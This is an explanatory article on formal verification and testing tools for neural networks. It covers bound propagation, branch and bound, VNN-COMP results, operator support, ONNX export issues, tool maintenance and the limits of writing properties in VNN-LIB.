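# Verification and testing tools for machine-learning components: how maturity and fit limit assurance, and how tools are chosen

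## What verification and testing tools do for learned components

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is usually a neural network, a chain of layers that each multiply their inputs by stored numbers (the weights), add up the results and pass the sums through a simple nonlinear function. The most common function, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the examples well enough. Engineers have trained networks to read road signs, advise pilots on avoiding collisions and support machinery maintenance. NASA (2024) uses the terms "machine learnt components" and "learning-enabled components" for learned components in aircraft systems.

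Anyone who wants to put such a network into a system that can hurt people has to show that it is safe enough. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) defines assurance as generating evidence that machine learning is sufficiently safe for its intended use. This evidence goes into an assurance case, an explanation of why people can trust the system in a particular application.

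Software tools supply part of the evidence. A verifier tries to prove that a network satisfies a stated property for every input in a given set. Testing tools run the network on chosen inputs and look for failures. They include test generators, coverage tools (which measure how much of the network a set of tests has exercised) and simulators.

### Why code review and statement coverage say little

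Conventional software has an established kind of evidence. In commercial aviation, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, developers link the software's behaviour to documented requirements and test that it meets each one. A reviewer can read the code that implements a requirement, and a coverage tool can list the statements that no test has run, which may contain undetected faults.

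An engineer can learn little about a trained network's behaviour from its code, which multiplies, adds and applies ReLU in loops and would be the same if the weights were random. Whether a driving network steers left or right depends on its weights, but there may be millions of them, and an engineer cannot identify which ones implement a given requirement. *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges* (2021) lists this opacity among the design problems of such systems, because deductive reasoning from code, metadata or architecture artefacts does not work on them.

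Statement coverage fails for the same reason. In a white paper by certification specialists from the aeronautics, railway and automotive industries, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, point out that most inputs execute the same code, so that covering every instruction, decision or path tells an engineer little about whether the behaviour is correct. Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, an early testing tool for deep networks, measured the effect. For most of the systems they tested, a single randomly picked input executed 100% of the code while activating fewer than 10% of the neurons. (Whether counting neurons is a better guide than counting statements is a separate question.)

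Ordinary tests are still useful for checking the code itself. Delseny and colleagues mention testing that the ReLU function works correctly, that convolutions do not overflow and that the floating-point arithmetic is right. A network can pass all of these tests and still misclassify a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

### The verification problem and its verdicts

A verifier checks a statement about behaviour. Given a network f, a condition P on inputs and a condition Q on outputs, the verification problem is to decide whether P(x) implies Q(f(x)) for every input x.

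*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance task for aircraft and the oldest benchmark in the field. The network receives five measurements of the aircraft and an intruder, including distance, angles and speeds, and outputs one of five advisories. One of the properties that the system's engineers wrote is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Here P is a set of intervals on the five measurements, and Q is a constraint on the output. Another common property, local robustness, requires every input within a small distance ε of a given input to produce an output within a small distance δ of the original output. Both properties cover inputs that appear in no data set, so good accuracy on recorded data does not show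 that the network satisfies them.

A verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input that meets P but whose output breaks Q. The verdict is "violated" if it finds one and "proven" if it establishes that none exists. The verifier may also finish without an answer ("unknown") or run out of its allotted time ("timeout"). Many tools confusingly print "unsat" for "proven" and "sat" for "violated". They do so because the usual file format describes the counterexample rather than the property, and "unsat" means that nothing satisfies that description.

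An unknown result or a timeout is no evidence for or against a property, which may hold by a wide margin even when the verifier cannot prove it. VNN-COMP, the annual competition of neural-network verifiers held since 2020, has a scoring rule that suits safety work. A correct "proven" or "violated" earns 10 points, an unknown, timeout or crash earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150 points (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

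A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proven. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns proven or violated, never unknown. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues divide verification methods into complete and incomplete ones. Complete methods turn the network and the negated property into constraints for a solver. They give precise answers but scale badly. Incomplete methods overestimate the set of outputs the network can produce, which takes less computation than finding it exactly. They are usually sound, because the overestimate contains every real output. But it may also contain outputs the network never produces, and these can make the tool raise a false alarm or return unknown for a true property.

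Verifiers do not always finish in the time allowed. The proposer of one VNN-COMP benchmark ran α,β-CROWN, which later won the 2026 competition, on 60,000 robustness properties with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and 2,994 of them (about 5%) timed out.

Lack of soundness is the more serious defect because it can put a false claim into an assurance case. Ladner and colleagues describe SobolBox, a 2026 entrant that estimates the range of a network's outputs by sampling inputs and then optimising from the most promising ones. Any error makes this range too narrow, because the search may miss more extreme outputs. SobolBox's developer therefore calls its reports that no violation exists "high-confidence but unsound".

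### Proof over a set, tests on samples

Every testing tool shares SobolBox's limitation, though most do not claim a proof. A test runs the network on one input and checks the output against a test oracle, the rule or source that determines the correct output. A thousand passed tests therefore show correct behavior only on those thousand inputs. Delseny and colleagues note that exhaustive testing is usually impossible, and that the usual way to reduce the number of tests, grouping inputs that should behave alike, hardly works when the input is a set of pixels. Testing on a massive scale also needs an automatic oracle, which is hard to build for images without more machine learning.

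A verifier does not need an oracle for each input, because Q defines the acceptable outputs for the whole input region. However, someone must be able to write P and Q as formulas. This is feasible for a collision-avoidance network with five measured inputs. Nobody has a formula over pixels for "there is a pedestrian in this picture", so engineers instead check local robustness around pictures that people have already labelled.

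Testing can also cover things that proof does not, such as the final code running on the target hardware or a whole vehicle in a simulator. Cordeiro and colleagues judge that existing software verifiers have difficulty with the size and complexity of neural-network code, and that automated testing is currently more effective there, although it cannot prove correctness. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, combines the two approaches. It first tests a fixed number of samples and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property, since one violation disproves the property without the computation a proof attempt would need.

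### A worked example

Take a network with one input, two ReLU neurons and one output:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The property is that y is at most 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1. A human reader can see that the network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 and the property is true, but a verifier has to establish this by calculation.

Most verifiers begin with bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, limits that the network's values cannot exceed. In the simplest version, these limits are plain intervals.

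1. The input x lies in [−1, 1], and so does −x.
2. ReLU removes the negative part, so each neuron's output lies in [0, 1].
3. The sum of the two lies in [0, 2].

The verdict is unknown because the bounds neither prove nor refute the property. The upper limit of 2 is above 1.5, but it is an overestimate, because y could equal 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time. The interval calculation ignores the fact that both neurons take the same input x.

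Branch and bound deals with this by splitting an undecided problem into smaller ones and bounding each of them. In this example, the input range can be split at x = 0. For x in [0, 1], the first neuron gives [0, 1] and the second gives exactly 0, so y lies in [0, 1]. For x in [−1, 0], the first gives exactly 0 and the second gives [0, 1], so y again lies in [0, 1]. The two halves cover every allowed input, so this proves that y always stays below 1.5. A test of a thousand values of x would also have passed, but it would have left the values between them unchecked.

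If the limit is lowered to 0.8, further splitting produces pieces such as [0.9, 1], where y lies in [0.9, 1] and so always exceeds the limit. Any x in that piece is a counterexample, which anyone can confirm by running the network on it.

Better bounds reduce the need to split. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these two linear bounds cancels x and shows that y is at most 1. This proves the original property without a split, because the linear bounds, unlike the intervals, preserve how both terms depend on the same input. Linear bound propagation is based on this idea, and Ladner and colleagues report that the best tools of 2026, like those of the year before, combine it with branch and bound on graphics processors. PyRAT, which came third, splits the input range on small problems and splits individual ReLU neurons into their "on" and "off"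 cases on larger ReLU networks. In the toy network, splitting the input range at zero also separates the "on" and "off" cases of both neurons.

Real networks have thousands of neurons, and every undecided one can double the number of pieces, so the computation required can grow steeply with network size. But a verifier that stops before splitting can leave many properties unproved. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant, searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. It proved 544 properties in the main track, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. Some of that gap must come from hardware, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but the lack of branch and bound probably accounts for much of it.

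### From trained model to safety evidence

The engine that does these calculations is a middle step in a process that starts with the trained model in the framework that produced it, such as PyTorch. An engineer exports the model to ONNX, the exchange format that most verifiers read. The verifier must support every operator (type of computation, such as convolution or softmax) in the exported file. The tool then analyses that file, and Cordeiro and colleagues observe that most publications on verification assume a guarantee about the ONNX version also holds for the original implementation.

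The next step is to specify the property, which most verifiers read in a text format called VNN-LIB. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) revises the format to cover richer properties than robustness. "Directly ahead and approaching" has to be written as numbers, in the scaled units the network takes as input. The engine then receives the network, the property and a time limit, and returns a verdict.

The engineer's next step depends on the verdict. A counterexample is easy to check and immediately useful. In the lifecycle that Ashmore and colleagues describe, a team goes back to collect more data or retrain when verification fails. A "proven" verdict is harder to check independently because no single run of the network can confirm it.

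Even a correct "proven" is not yet safety evidence about the system. Cordeiro and colleagues break the remaining argument into three claims:

- The network satisfies its property.
- If so, the network together with the code that prepares its inputs and interprets its outputs satisfies a requirement in real-world terms, such as distances and speeds.
- If that holds, the whole program satisfies its own requirement.

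A verifier provides only the first, so the engineer has to argue for the rest by other means. A mistake in scaling the inputs, for example, can make a correct proof irrelevant. Regulators have begun to consider where such proofs belong. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study by the European aviation safety regulator and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, examined formal methods as part of "learning assurance", one of the building blocks of the agency's plan for AI.

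### Tool maturity and tool-to-domain fit

This chain can fail because a tool is too immature or because it fits the application poorly. Tool maturity is the extent to which a tool is maintained, documented, tested and usable by people other than its developers. Tool-to-domain fit is how well the models, properties and sizes that a tool handles match those of the application.

At first, immaturity often meant that outsiders could not obtain a tool. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Testing of Machine Learning Programs* (2019) covered 37 papers, nine of which presented tools for practitioners, but only three of those tools were available for download. Availability has since improved, but a tool that anyone can install may still be unready. Agate, a newcomer to VNN-COMP in 2026, used the valid method from the worked example, interval bounds with input splitting. However, a last-minute bug in the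 code that writes out counterexamples made the counterexamples invalid. The organisers counted 955 results as incorrect, and Agate finished last with a score of zero. Its developer, who had described it as an early implementation, has since fixed the bug and extended the tests.

Bright, from the University of Kent, shows how fit can limit a tool's use. It came seventh of thirteen in the main track and solved 2,048 problems, but it accepts only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations, and it entered 11 of the track's 24 benchmarks. A team whose controller uses a sigmoid (a smooth S-shaped function) instead of ReLU cannot use Bright as it stands, however reliable the tool is on the networks it accepts.

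Debugging and documentation can fix an immature tool, but when a tool fits a problem poorly, engineers need to use a different tool, extend the current one or change the problem. The cersyve benchmark in VNN-COMP is an example of changing the problem. Its safety property involves a learned safety certificate, the dynamics of the controlled system and a control policy. Standard verifiers do not accept a property in this form, so all three parts are merged into a single network. Each control task has two such networks, one with a pre-trained certificate and one with a fine-tuned certificate. Any verifier that supports the operators can read the merged network, but an engineer who uses this approach for a real controller also has to show that the network models the system faithfully.

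## Which network architectures the tools accept

A verifier handles only the operators for which its developers have written rules, while PyTorch runs almost any computation a designer can write. An engineer who loads a trained network into a verifier may therefore get an error about an unsupported operator. Transformers, which are used in today's language models and many vision systems, contain several operators that older tools don't support.

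### Why each operator needs new code

Running an operator is much easier than bounding its output. To run a sigmoid, a program evaluates one formula at one number. A verifier must take an interval of possible inputs and return limits on the output that hold for all of them. The formula alone does not supply these limits, so someone has to derive, program and test a rule for the sigmoid. Tools that pass the network to a constraint solver instead need the operator encoded as constraints, which takes the same kind of work.

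In *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, LeCates and Wu (2026) describe how a developer adds support for an operation to their tool, Luna. The developer first writes a parser that recognises the operation in an ONNX file and extracts its shapes, weights and settings. The developer then writes an interval rule and two linear bounds, one above the function and one below. Often several lines are valid bounds, and the developer can add code that lets Luna search for the best slope. For a ReLU whose input can be negative or positive, any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound. The slope that gives the tightest result depends on the rest of the network.

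Luna covers fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and some operations that only rearrange or select numbers. The level of support varies by operator. For example, Luna has linear bounds for the sigmoid but no slope search. Its list of supported operations does not include softmax, multiplication of two variables or max pooling (which keeps the largest of a group of neighbouring values).

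The Python library auto_LiRPA does much of this work for its users. They define the network's computation in PyTorch, and the library derives bounds for the whole graph of operations. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools of 2025, use it to compute their bounds, so a gap in the library is likely to affect both.

A wrong rule can make the whole verifier unsound. Developers can test a rule by running the operation on many inputs and checking that every result lies within the computed bounds, although this cannot replace deriving the rule. alabsystems' *ny*, a new verifier written in Rust, includes an automated test of this kind.

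### Products and softmax in attention

Ordinary layers multiply variables only by fixed weights. The limits on 3x follow exactly from the limits on x, so these multiplications cause no difficulty. Attention, the characteristic operation of a transformer, multiplies variables by each other. It compares parts of the input, such as words or patches of an image, by multiplying two tables of numbers called queries (Q) and keys (K), and the network computes both tables from the same input. Softmax turns the resulting scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights then multiply a third table, the values (V). *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) gives the whole operation as

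softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

where √d_k is a fixed scaling factor.

To see what a rule for products looks like, take u between 0 and 2 and v between 1 and 3. Plain intervals show only that uv lies in [0, 6]. Linear bounds come from multiplying quantities that cannot be negative:

- u ≥ 0 and v − 1 ≥ 0, so u(v − 1) ≥ 0, which means u ≤ uv.
- u ≥ 0 and 3 − v ≥ 0, so u(3 − v) ≥ 0, which means uv ≤ 3u.

Suppose the network then subtracts u from the product. The interval calculation gives [0, 6] − [0, 2] = [−2, 6]. With the linear bounds, uv − u is at least u − u = 0 and at most 3u − u = 2u, which cannot exceed 4. The range [0, 4] is exact because, as in the absolute-value example, the linear bounds preserve the dependence on the shared variable. Starting from 2 − u ≥ 0 instead of u ≥ 0 gives two more bounds in the same way, uv ≤ u + 2v − 2 and uv ≥ 3u + 2v − 6.

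A tool built for ReLU layers cannot accommodate such a rule because its bounding code expects a function of one variable, and a product has to pass its bounds back to two. Splitting also works less well. A ReLU split at zero becomes two linear pieces, which is why branch and bound can eventually settle any property of a ReLU network, but a product stays curved on every piece, however small. At u = 1 and v = 2 the true product is 2, but the four bounds together only place it between 1 and 3. Splitting the range of u at 1 halves the largest error, from 1 to 0.5, and further splits keep halving it but never bring it to zero.

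MathWorks, which sells MATLAB, documents the β-CROWN method as complete only for networks whose nonlinear functions consist of straight pieces. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* extends splitting to sigmoid, tanh, sine and GeLU functions, and to the multiplications in vision transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. These functions have no natural split point like the ReLU's zero, so the method computes good split points in advance and looks them up during verification. It is now part of α,β-CROWN.

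Softmax needs its own rule because every output depends on every score. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) considers a verifier that has an interval for each score and must find the largest possible value of a weighted sum of the softmax outputs. The paper proves that the largest value occurs when every score is at one end of its interval. With 100 scores, that leaves 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, but the number worth checking grows only linearly with the number of scores.

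The softmax outputs add up to 1, so the weighted sum is an average of its coefficients. Raising a score pulls the average towards that score's coefficient. At the maximum, scores with high coefficients are therefore at their upper limits and the others are at their lower limits, so the tool only has to sort the coefficients and find the cut-off between the two groups.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi report significantly more proofs on attention models trained on three standard small-image datasets, and results that match or beat those of α-CROWN and branch and bound with a fraction of the computation. They also prove that no sound rule can do better from the score intervals alone, so further progress requires information about how the scores depend on one another and on the values they multiply.

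### How benchmark authors changed their networks

Benchmark authors often changed a network when the tools could not handle it. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reproduces their own accounts of these changes.

Some networks can be converted to an architecture the tools accept without changing the function they compute. A two-level lattice network has several parallel computation paths, but many tools accept only a plain sequence of fully connected layers. The benchmark's author stacked the paths into such a sequence and set the unused connections to zero. Apart from rounding differences, a proof about the stacked network therefore also holds for the original.

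Removing a final softmax is almost as harmless. Contextual Robustness, a package that uses Marabou to check classifiers against image transformations, requires users to remove it first and provides a function to do so. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so removing it doesn't change the predicted class, and a proof that the transformations never change that class also holds for the original network. A requirement of at least 90% confidence is harder to transfer to the network without softmax, because softmax determines the confidence.

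Other benchmarks contain a different network from the one in the application. The NN4Sys benchmark includes learned indexes, which help a database find its records. The original design was a tree of networks in which the first network's prediction determined which one ran next. Verifiers did not support choosing a network this way, so the benchmark uses a single larger network trained to do the whole job.

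For object detection, the α,β-CROWN team replaced YOLOv2's backbone, the layers that extract features from the image, with a much smaller network. The modified detector takes images of 52 by 52 pixels.

The same team's vision transformers have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters, and they use batch normalisation instead of the usual layer normalisation. Both operations rescale numbers inside the network. Layer normalisation divides by a spread computed from the current input, so a verifier has to bound a quotient of two variables. Batch normalisation uses constants stored during training, so it is a linear function once training is over. The two models reach about 60% and 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, which is far below what ordinary classifiers achieve.

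In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, the task is to show that a learned controller keeps a quadrotor stable. A small ReLU network trained to imitate the quadrotor's motion replaces the physics equations, so the problem no longer contains trigonometric functions.

A proof about a replacement network shows that the tool can handle that kind of network, but it provides no direct evidence about the original, which has different weights and may fail on inputs where the replacement is safe. An engineer could connect the two by bounding the difference between their outputs. If the replacement's output never exceeds 1.4, and the two outputs never differ by more than 0.1 on the same input, the original's output never exceeds 1.5. Cordeiro and colleagues call this kind of similarity "equivalence" and list it as a property that verifiers can check. But checking it requires a tool that accepts the original network,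 and the engineer used a replacement because no such tool was available.

Deploying the altered network is more practical. A team that ships the single large index network can use its proof directly, but the network must perform well enough to be worth shipping, and a vision transformer with 60% accuracy probably does not.

The competition's language benchmark, safeNLP, avoids the problem by leaving the language model out of the proof. The language model, Sentence-BERT, first turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding). The verifier receives only a small classifier with 128 ReLU neurons, which takes 30 numbers as input and sorts sentences into two classes. One of the benchmark's two versions concerns users who ask a chatbot whether it is human.

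The method generates variants of each sentence that keep its meaning, by changing characters and words and by using another language model to rephrase it. The verifier then has to show that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the smallest box around the variants' embeddings. The proof does not cover a rephrasing whose embedding falls outside the box, and it does not constrain where Sentence-BERT puts a new sentence. Such a proof may be acceptable for a filter in front of a chatbot, which is one use suggested in the paper, but it does not verify the chatbot's own answers.

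### What the current tools document

Kaulen and colleagues also reproduce the developers' descriptions of their tools, which vary considerably in detail. In the table below, the note on residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, comes from Ladner and colleagues. The entry for Marabou comes from König's doctoral thesis, *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025), which compares verifiers from a user's point of view.

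| Tool | Documented architectures and functions |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Convolutional, residual and recurrent networks, transformers and general graphs; ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, trigonometric functions, max and average pooling |
| NeuralSAT | No list of layers in its description; uses auto_LiRPA for bounds |
| PyRAT | Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, transformers; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax, floor |
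| NNV | Feed-forward, convolutional, recurrent and image-segmentation networks; neural differential equations; controllers in a feedback loop |
| CORA | No list of layers in its description; its 2025 benchmarks included convolutional and residual networks and sigmoids, but no transformers |
| nnenum | ReLU networks with any linear layer that the standard ONNX software runs; some residual connections since 2026 |
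| Marabou | ReLU, sigmoid, max pooling |

An entry in this table means that the tool can process the operator, not that it can prove anything useful about a network that contains it. König tested eight verifiers with their default settings on 79 image classifiers and gave each tool only the networks it could process. Of the five tools that ran on CPUs, only Marabou accepted max pooling. It solved 5 of 400 problems on networks trained to read handwritten digits and none of 100 on CIFAR-10 networks. The three tools that ran on GPUs did better, and at least one of them solved 128 of the 400 and 64 of the 100. The guarantee can also depend on the operator. For example, PyRAT is complete for ReLU networks, but its developers don't claim this for networks with softmax.

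The easiest tools to use may accept the fewest networks. *NeVer2* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2024) describes a program with a graphical interface for engineers who know their field but have little experience of verification. A user can draw, train and verify a network without writing code. The program's verification method covers linear layers, ReLU and the sigmoid, which is enough for many small controllers but excludes transformers.

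Engineers may soon be able to compare tools without reading a description of each one. Verifiers that conform to VNN-LIB 2.0 have a "supports" command that reports their capabilities. The VNN-LIB Solver Database installs each registered tool, runs the command and stores the result in searchable form. These reports are still the developers' own claims, so a trial run on the actual network is a better check.

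### Exporting a network to ONNX

A tool's list of supported operators applies to the ONNX file, which may contain different operators from the designer's code. Older versions of ONNX have no operator for layer normalisation, so exporters write it out as averages, subtractions, squares, a square root and a division. Newer versions have a single operator for it. A verifier may support only one of these forms, so whether the network loads can depend on an export setting.

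Some tools need a second conversion. α,β-CROWN computes its bounds in PyTorch, so it must convert ONNX networks back to PyTorch. Its developers maintain their own copy of a conversion library, Verified-Intelligence's *ONNX to PyTorch*, with several fixes. They warn in the documentation that the converted model may give unexpected results when it processes more than one input at a time.

Each conversion can change the network without producing an error, so an engineer should run the original and converted networks on the same inputs and compare the outputs. The verifier ny has a command that locates where two versions of a model diverge.

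Version conflicts are more common and easier to notice. DNNV is a framework that lets a user write a property once and run any of nine verifiers on it. According to the *dnnv* entry in the repository index Ecosyste.ms, it needs Python below 3.10, the ONNX library below 1.11 and TensorFlow below 2.8. Its bundled copy of the verifier VeriNet requires exactly PyTorch 1.4.0. A team that trains with current software has to export its network to an older ONNX version, which may lack an operator the network uses.

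### Which tools still have maintainers

DNNV's requirements are old because its development has nearly stopped. Its listed version, 0.6.0, dates from August 2022, and Ecosyste.ms recorded no proposed code changes in the year before it last checked the project. Python 3.9, the newest version DNNV accepts, stopped receiving security fixes in October 2025.

The status of ERAN, once a leading verifier, is less clear. ETH Zurich's documentation, *ETH Robustness Analyzer for Neural Networks (ERAN)*, lists fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and max pooling. It does not describe the tool as abandoned, and Cordeiro and colleagues still named ERAN among the available verifiers in 2025. But the newest publication in the documentation dates from 2022, and the installation steps download Gurobi 9.1.2, a commercial optimisation solver. A user's copy of the code,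 indexed as Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / mbp28 / eran*, requires exactly version 1.5.0 of the ONNX library, which is too old even for DNNV.

The team behind Vehicle, a language for writing properties, listed ERAN as a possible addition to the verifiers Vehicle can call. Vehicle's *Verifier Backends* notes that ERAN has no continuous integration (automatic tests after each change to the code). König left ERAN out of the comparison because a newer tool, MN-BaB, had superseded it. A new project would need a strong reason to choose ERAN, such as existing results that depend on it.

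Research groups often replace a tool instead of maintaining it. König treats Reluplex as superseded by Marabou, and Planet by BaB. The β-CROWN repository now contains only the commands for reproducing the original paper's results, because its developers merged the code into α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its 2025 competition entry in a separate repository and directs other users to the main version. An engineer who cites a competition result may therefore have installed different code from the code that produced it.

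An unmaintained tool can still be adequate for a network that will never change. DNNV, for example, comes as a Docker image, a package that preserves the old software and its dependencies, although it leaves out verifiers that depend on Gurobi. Such a tool is a poor choice for a product whose designers will retrain the network for years and may want a newer architecture.

α,β-CROWN looks like the safest choice on this count. It has a large team and regular additions, and MathWorks offers an interface to it from MATLAB, which many control engineers already use. Smaller projects are active too. In 2026 nnenum's developers reduced the memory that convolutions need, besides adding the residual connections in the table. alabsystems describes ny as research software that has not reached version 1.0, and its public history consists of a single commit (one recorded change), so outsiders cannot yet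 judge how well its developers will maintain it.

A team that needs a missing operator can add it to an open-source tool by following steps like those for Luna. Coding agents seem well suited to writing the parser and the tests, but neither the tool descriptions in the 2025 competition report nor ny's documentation mentions an agent adding operator support. If an agent proposed a new linear bound, someone would still have to prove it, as with u ≤ uv above.

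## How properties are written, and why interfaces fit one case study

Once a verifier can load a network, an engineer has to write the requirement in a form the tool can read. Most tools take an interval for each input and a simple condition on the outputs. This form suits local robustness and ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark. Engineers with other kinds of requirement usually have to rewrite the requirement, the network or both.

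### The ACAS Xu properties

ACAS Xu consists of 45 small networks and ten properties, although Cordeiro and colleagues count nine properties. Each network takes the same five measurements as inputs. The advice also depends on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The designers trained a separate network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine time values, rather than adding these two variables as inputs.

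Property 3 covers an intruder that is directly ahead and approaching. As intervals, it looks like this:

| Input | In physical units | As the network receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 1,500 to 1,800 feet | −0.3035 to −0.2986 |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians | −0.0095 to 0.0095 |
| Intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own | 3.10 to 3.14 radians | 0.4934 to 0.5 |
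| Own speed | 980 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |
| Intruder's speed | 960 to 1,200 feet per second | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The network gives each of the five advisories a score, and the advisory with the lowest score is selected. The property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. The property file describes a counterexample, so it contains the ten limits in the right-hand column and four output conditions that put the score for "clear of conflict" at or below each of the others.

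To specify local robustness for an image classifier, the engineer only has to write a small interval around the value of each pixel and require the correct class to keep the best score.

Much of the documentation for these tools uses the same two examples: ACAS Xu and local robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* and *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, both new in release R2026a, are steps in one long ACAS Xu tutorial. The changelog in OCaml's *package caisar* lists the first public manual for CAISAR, a platform that runs several verifiers. The manual's examples are ACAS Xu and MNIST robustness.

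Other small controllers can fit the form equally well. *Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) uses a network for adaptive cruise control. Its inputs are the car's speed (0 to 50), the relative speed of the car in front (−50 to 50) and the distance between them (0 to 150). The acceleration it suggests must stay between −3 and 1. An engineer with such a requirement can write the property in a few minutes.

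### What VNN-LIB 1.0 leaves out

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB covers one run of one network with a single input table and a single output table. A property cannot refer to a second network or a hidden neuron.

It also has no notation for a whole table of numbers (a tensor), so every pixel needs its own lines. Cordeiro and colleagues give the example of a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines in the file, for a network with 792 inputs and ten classes. A file cannot refer to a data set either, so an engineer who wants to check robustness around 10,000 pictures has to write a script that generates the properties for each one.

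The engineer must also negate the requirement by hand. In the cruise-control example, "the acceleration is between −3 and 1" becomes "the acceleration is below −3 or above 1". This step is easy to get wrong, and published descriptions of the format differ on which condition the file should contain. Demarchi and colleagues describe the output condition as the safe zone, but under the competition rules reported by Kaulen and colleagues, the file defines a counterexample. If the file contains the safe zone and the verifier follows the competition rules, it will search for an input that produces an acceptable acceleration, find one at once and report a violation.

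Such disagreements can persist because version 1.0 has no formal syntax or semantics. It does not define exactly what a file may contain or which mathematical problem the file represents. According to *VNN-LIB 2.0*, developers have implemented mutually incompatible variants of the format.

The numbering of table entries can also cause errors. One of the two notations that Demarchi and colleagues allow numbers all entries in a single sequence. They call this sequence row-major, meaning that it runs along each row in turn, but their formula runs down each column. In a table with two rows and three columns, counting from zero, the second entry of the top row is number 1 in row-major order but number 2 by the formula. If an engineer numbered the pixels of a square picture one way and a tool developer used the other, the verifier would check robustness around a picture flipped across its diagonal.

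### Monotonicity and the comparison of two runs

Some requirements compare two runs of the same network. Monotonicity, for example, can require that the output never falls when an input rises. The competition includes monotonicity properties for networks that estimate how many records a database query will return, and for Collins Aerospace's networks, which predict how much longer an aircraft component will last.

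For a network f with one input, the property is that f(x + d) ≥ f(x) for every x and every d ≥ 0. VNN-LIB 1.0 has variables for only one of these two runs, so the engineer has to build a new network:

g(x, d) = f(x + d) − f(x)

The network g contains two copies of f with the same weights, an addition before one copy, and a subtraction after both. The property is now that g is never negative, which fits the ACAS Xu form.

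The joined network can be harder to analyse than its size suggests. Suppose that f is a single ReLU, with x between −1 and 1 and d between 0 and 1. ReLU never decreases, so the property is true. Plain intervals place f(x + d) in [0, 2] and f(x) in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2] and the verdict is unknown. Splitting at x = 0 gives two cases:

- For x in [−1, 0], f(x) is 0 and f(x + d) cannot be negative, so g is at least 0.
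- For x in [0, 1], both copies simply pass on their inputs, so g = (x + d) − x = d, which is at least 0.

The calculation for x in [0, 1] works only if the verifier tracks x through both copies, as linear bounds do. Plain intervals still give [−1, 2] for this range. Splitting the range further shrinks the negative part but never removes it.

*VNN-LIB 2.0* criticises this workaround because a verifier given one merged network cannot reuse the bounds of one copy for the other. It also objects that the analysed file differs from the one the product will run, so the engineer has to show that both halves match the deployed network.

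### Moving part of the property into the network

Competition authors have used the same trick for requirements that involve no comparison but still do not fit the format. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce two examples.

In the ml4acopf benchmark, a network predicts how to operate an electricity grid, and the benchmark tests how badly these predictions can break physical and operating limits, such as the maximum power flow on a line. The equations for these limits contain sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB does not support. The benchmark therefore includes the equations as extra layers after the predicting network. The combined network outputs the size of each violation, so the property only has to state that each violation stays within a tolerance.

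This solution is harder to verify because the added part uses sigmoid, quadratic and trigonometric functions, while the predicting part uses only matrix multiplication and ReLU. Four of the seven tools in the 2025 competition entered the benchmark, and one of them, SobolBox, cannot prove a property.

LinearizeNN concerns a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its authors had approximated the controller with linear formulas and wanted to prove how far the network can depart from them. With one input, the property is

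ax + b + L ≤ f(x) ≤ ax + b + U

where L and U are the allowed errors. The limits on the output depend on x, but the authors could not write such limits in VNN-LIB. They added a connection that carries the inputs unchanged to the output, followed by a linear layer. That layer can compute f(x) − ax − b, which only has to stay between the fixed numbers L and U. This change is milder than the one in ml4acopf, because the additions are linear and a verifier can bound them easily.

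In both benchmarks, the ONNX file now contains part of the requirement. The property file gives only a number and a tolerance, so a reviewer has to inspect the added layers to find out what the number means. If the power equations had a wrong sign, a valid proof would establish something other than the intended requirement.

### VNN-LIB 2.0

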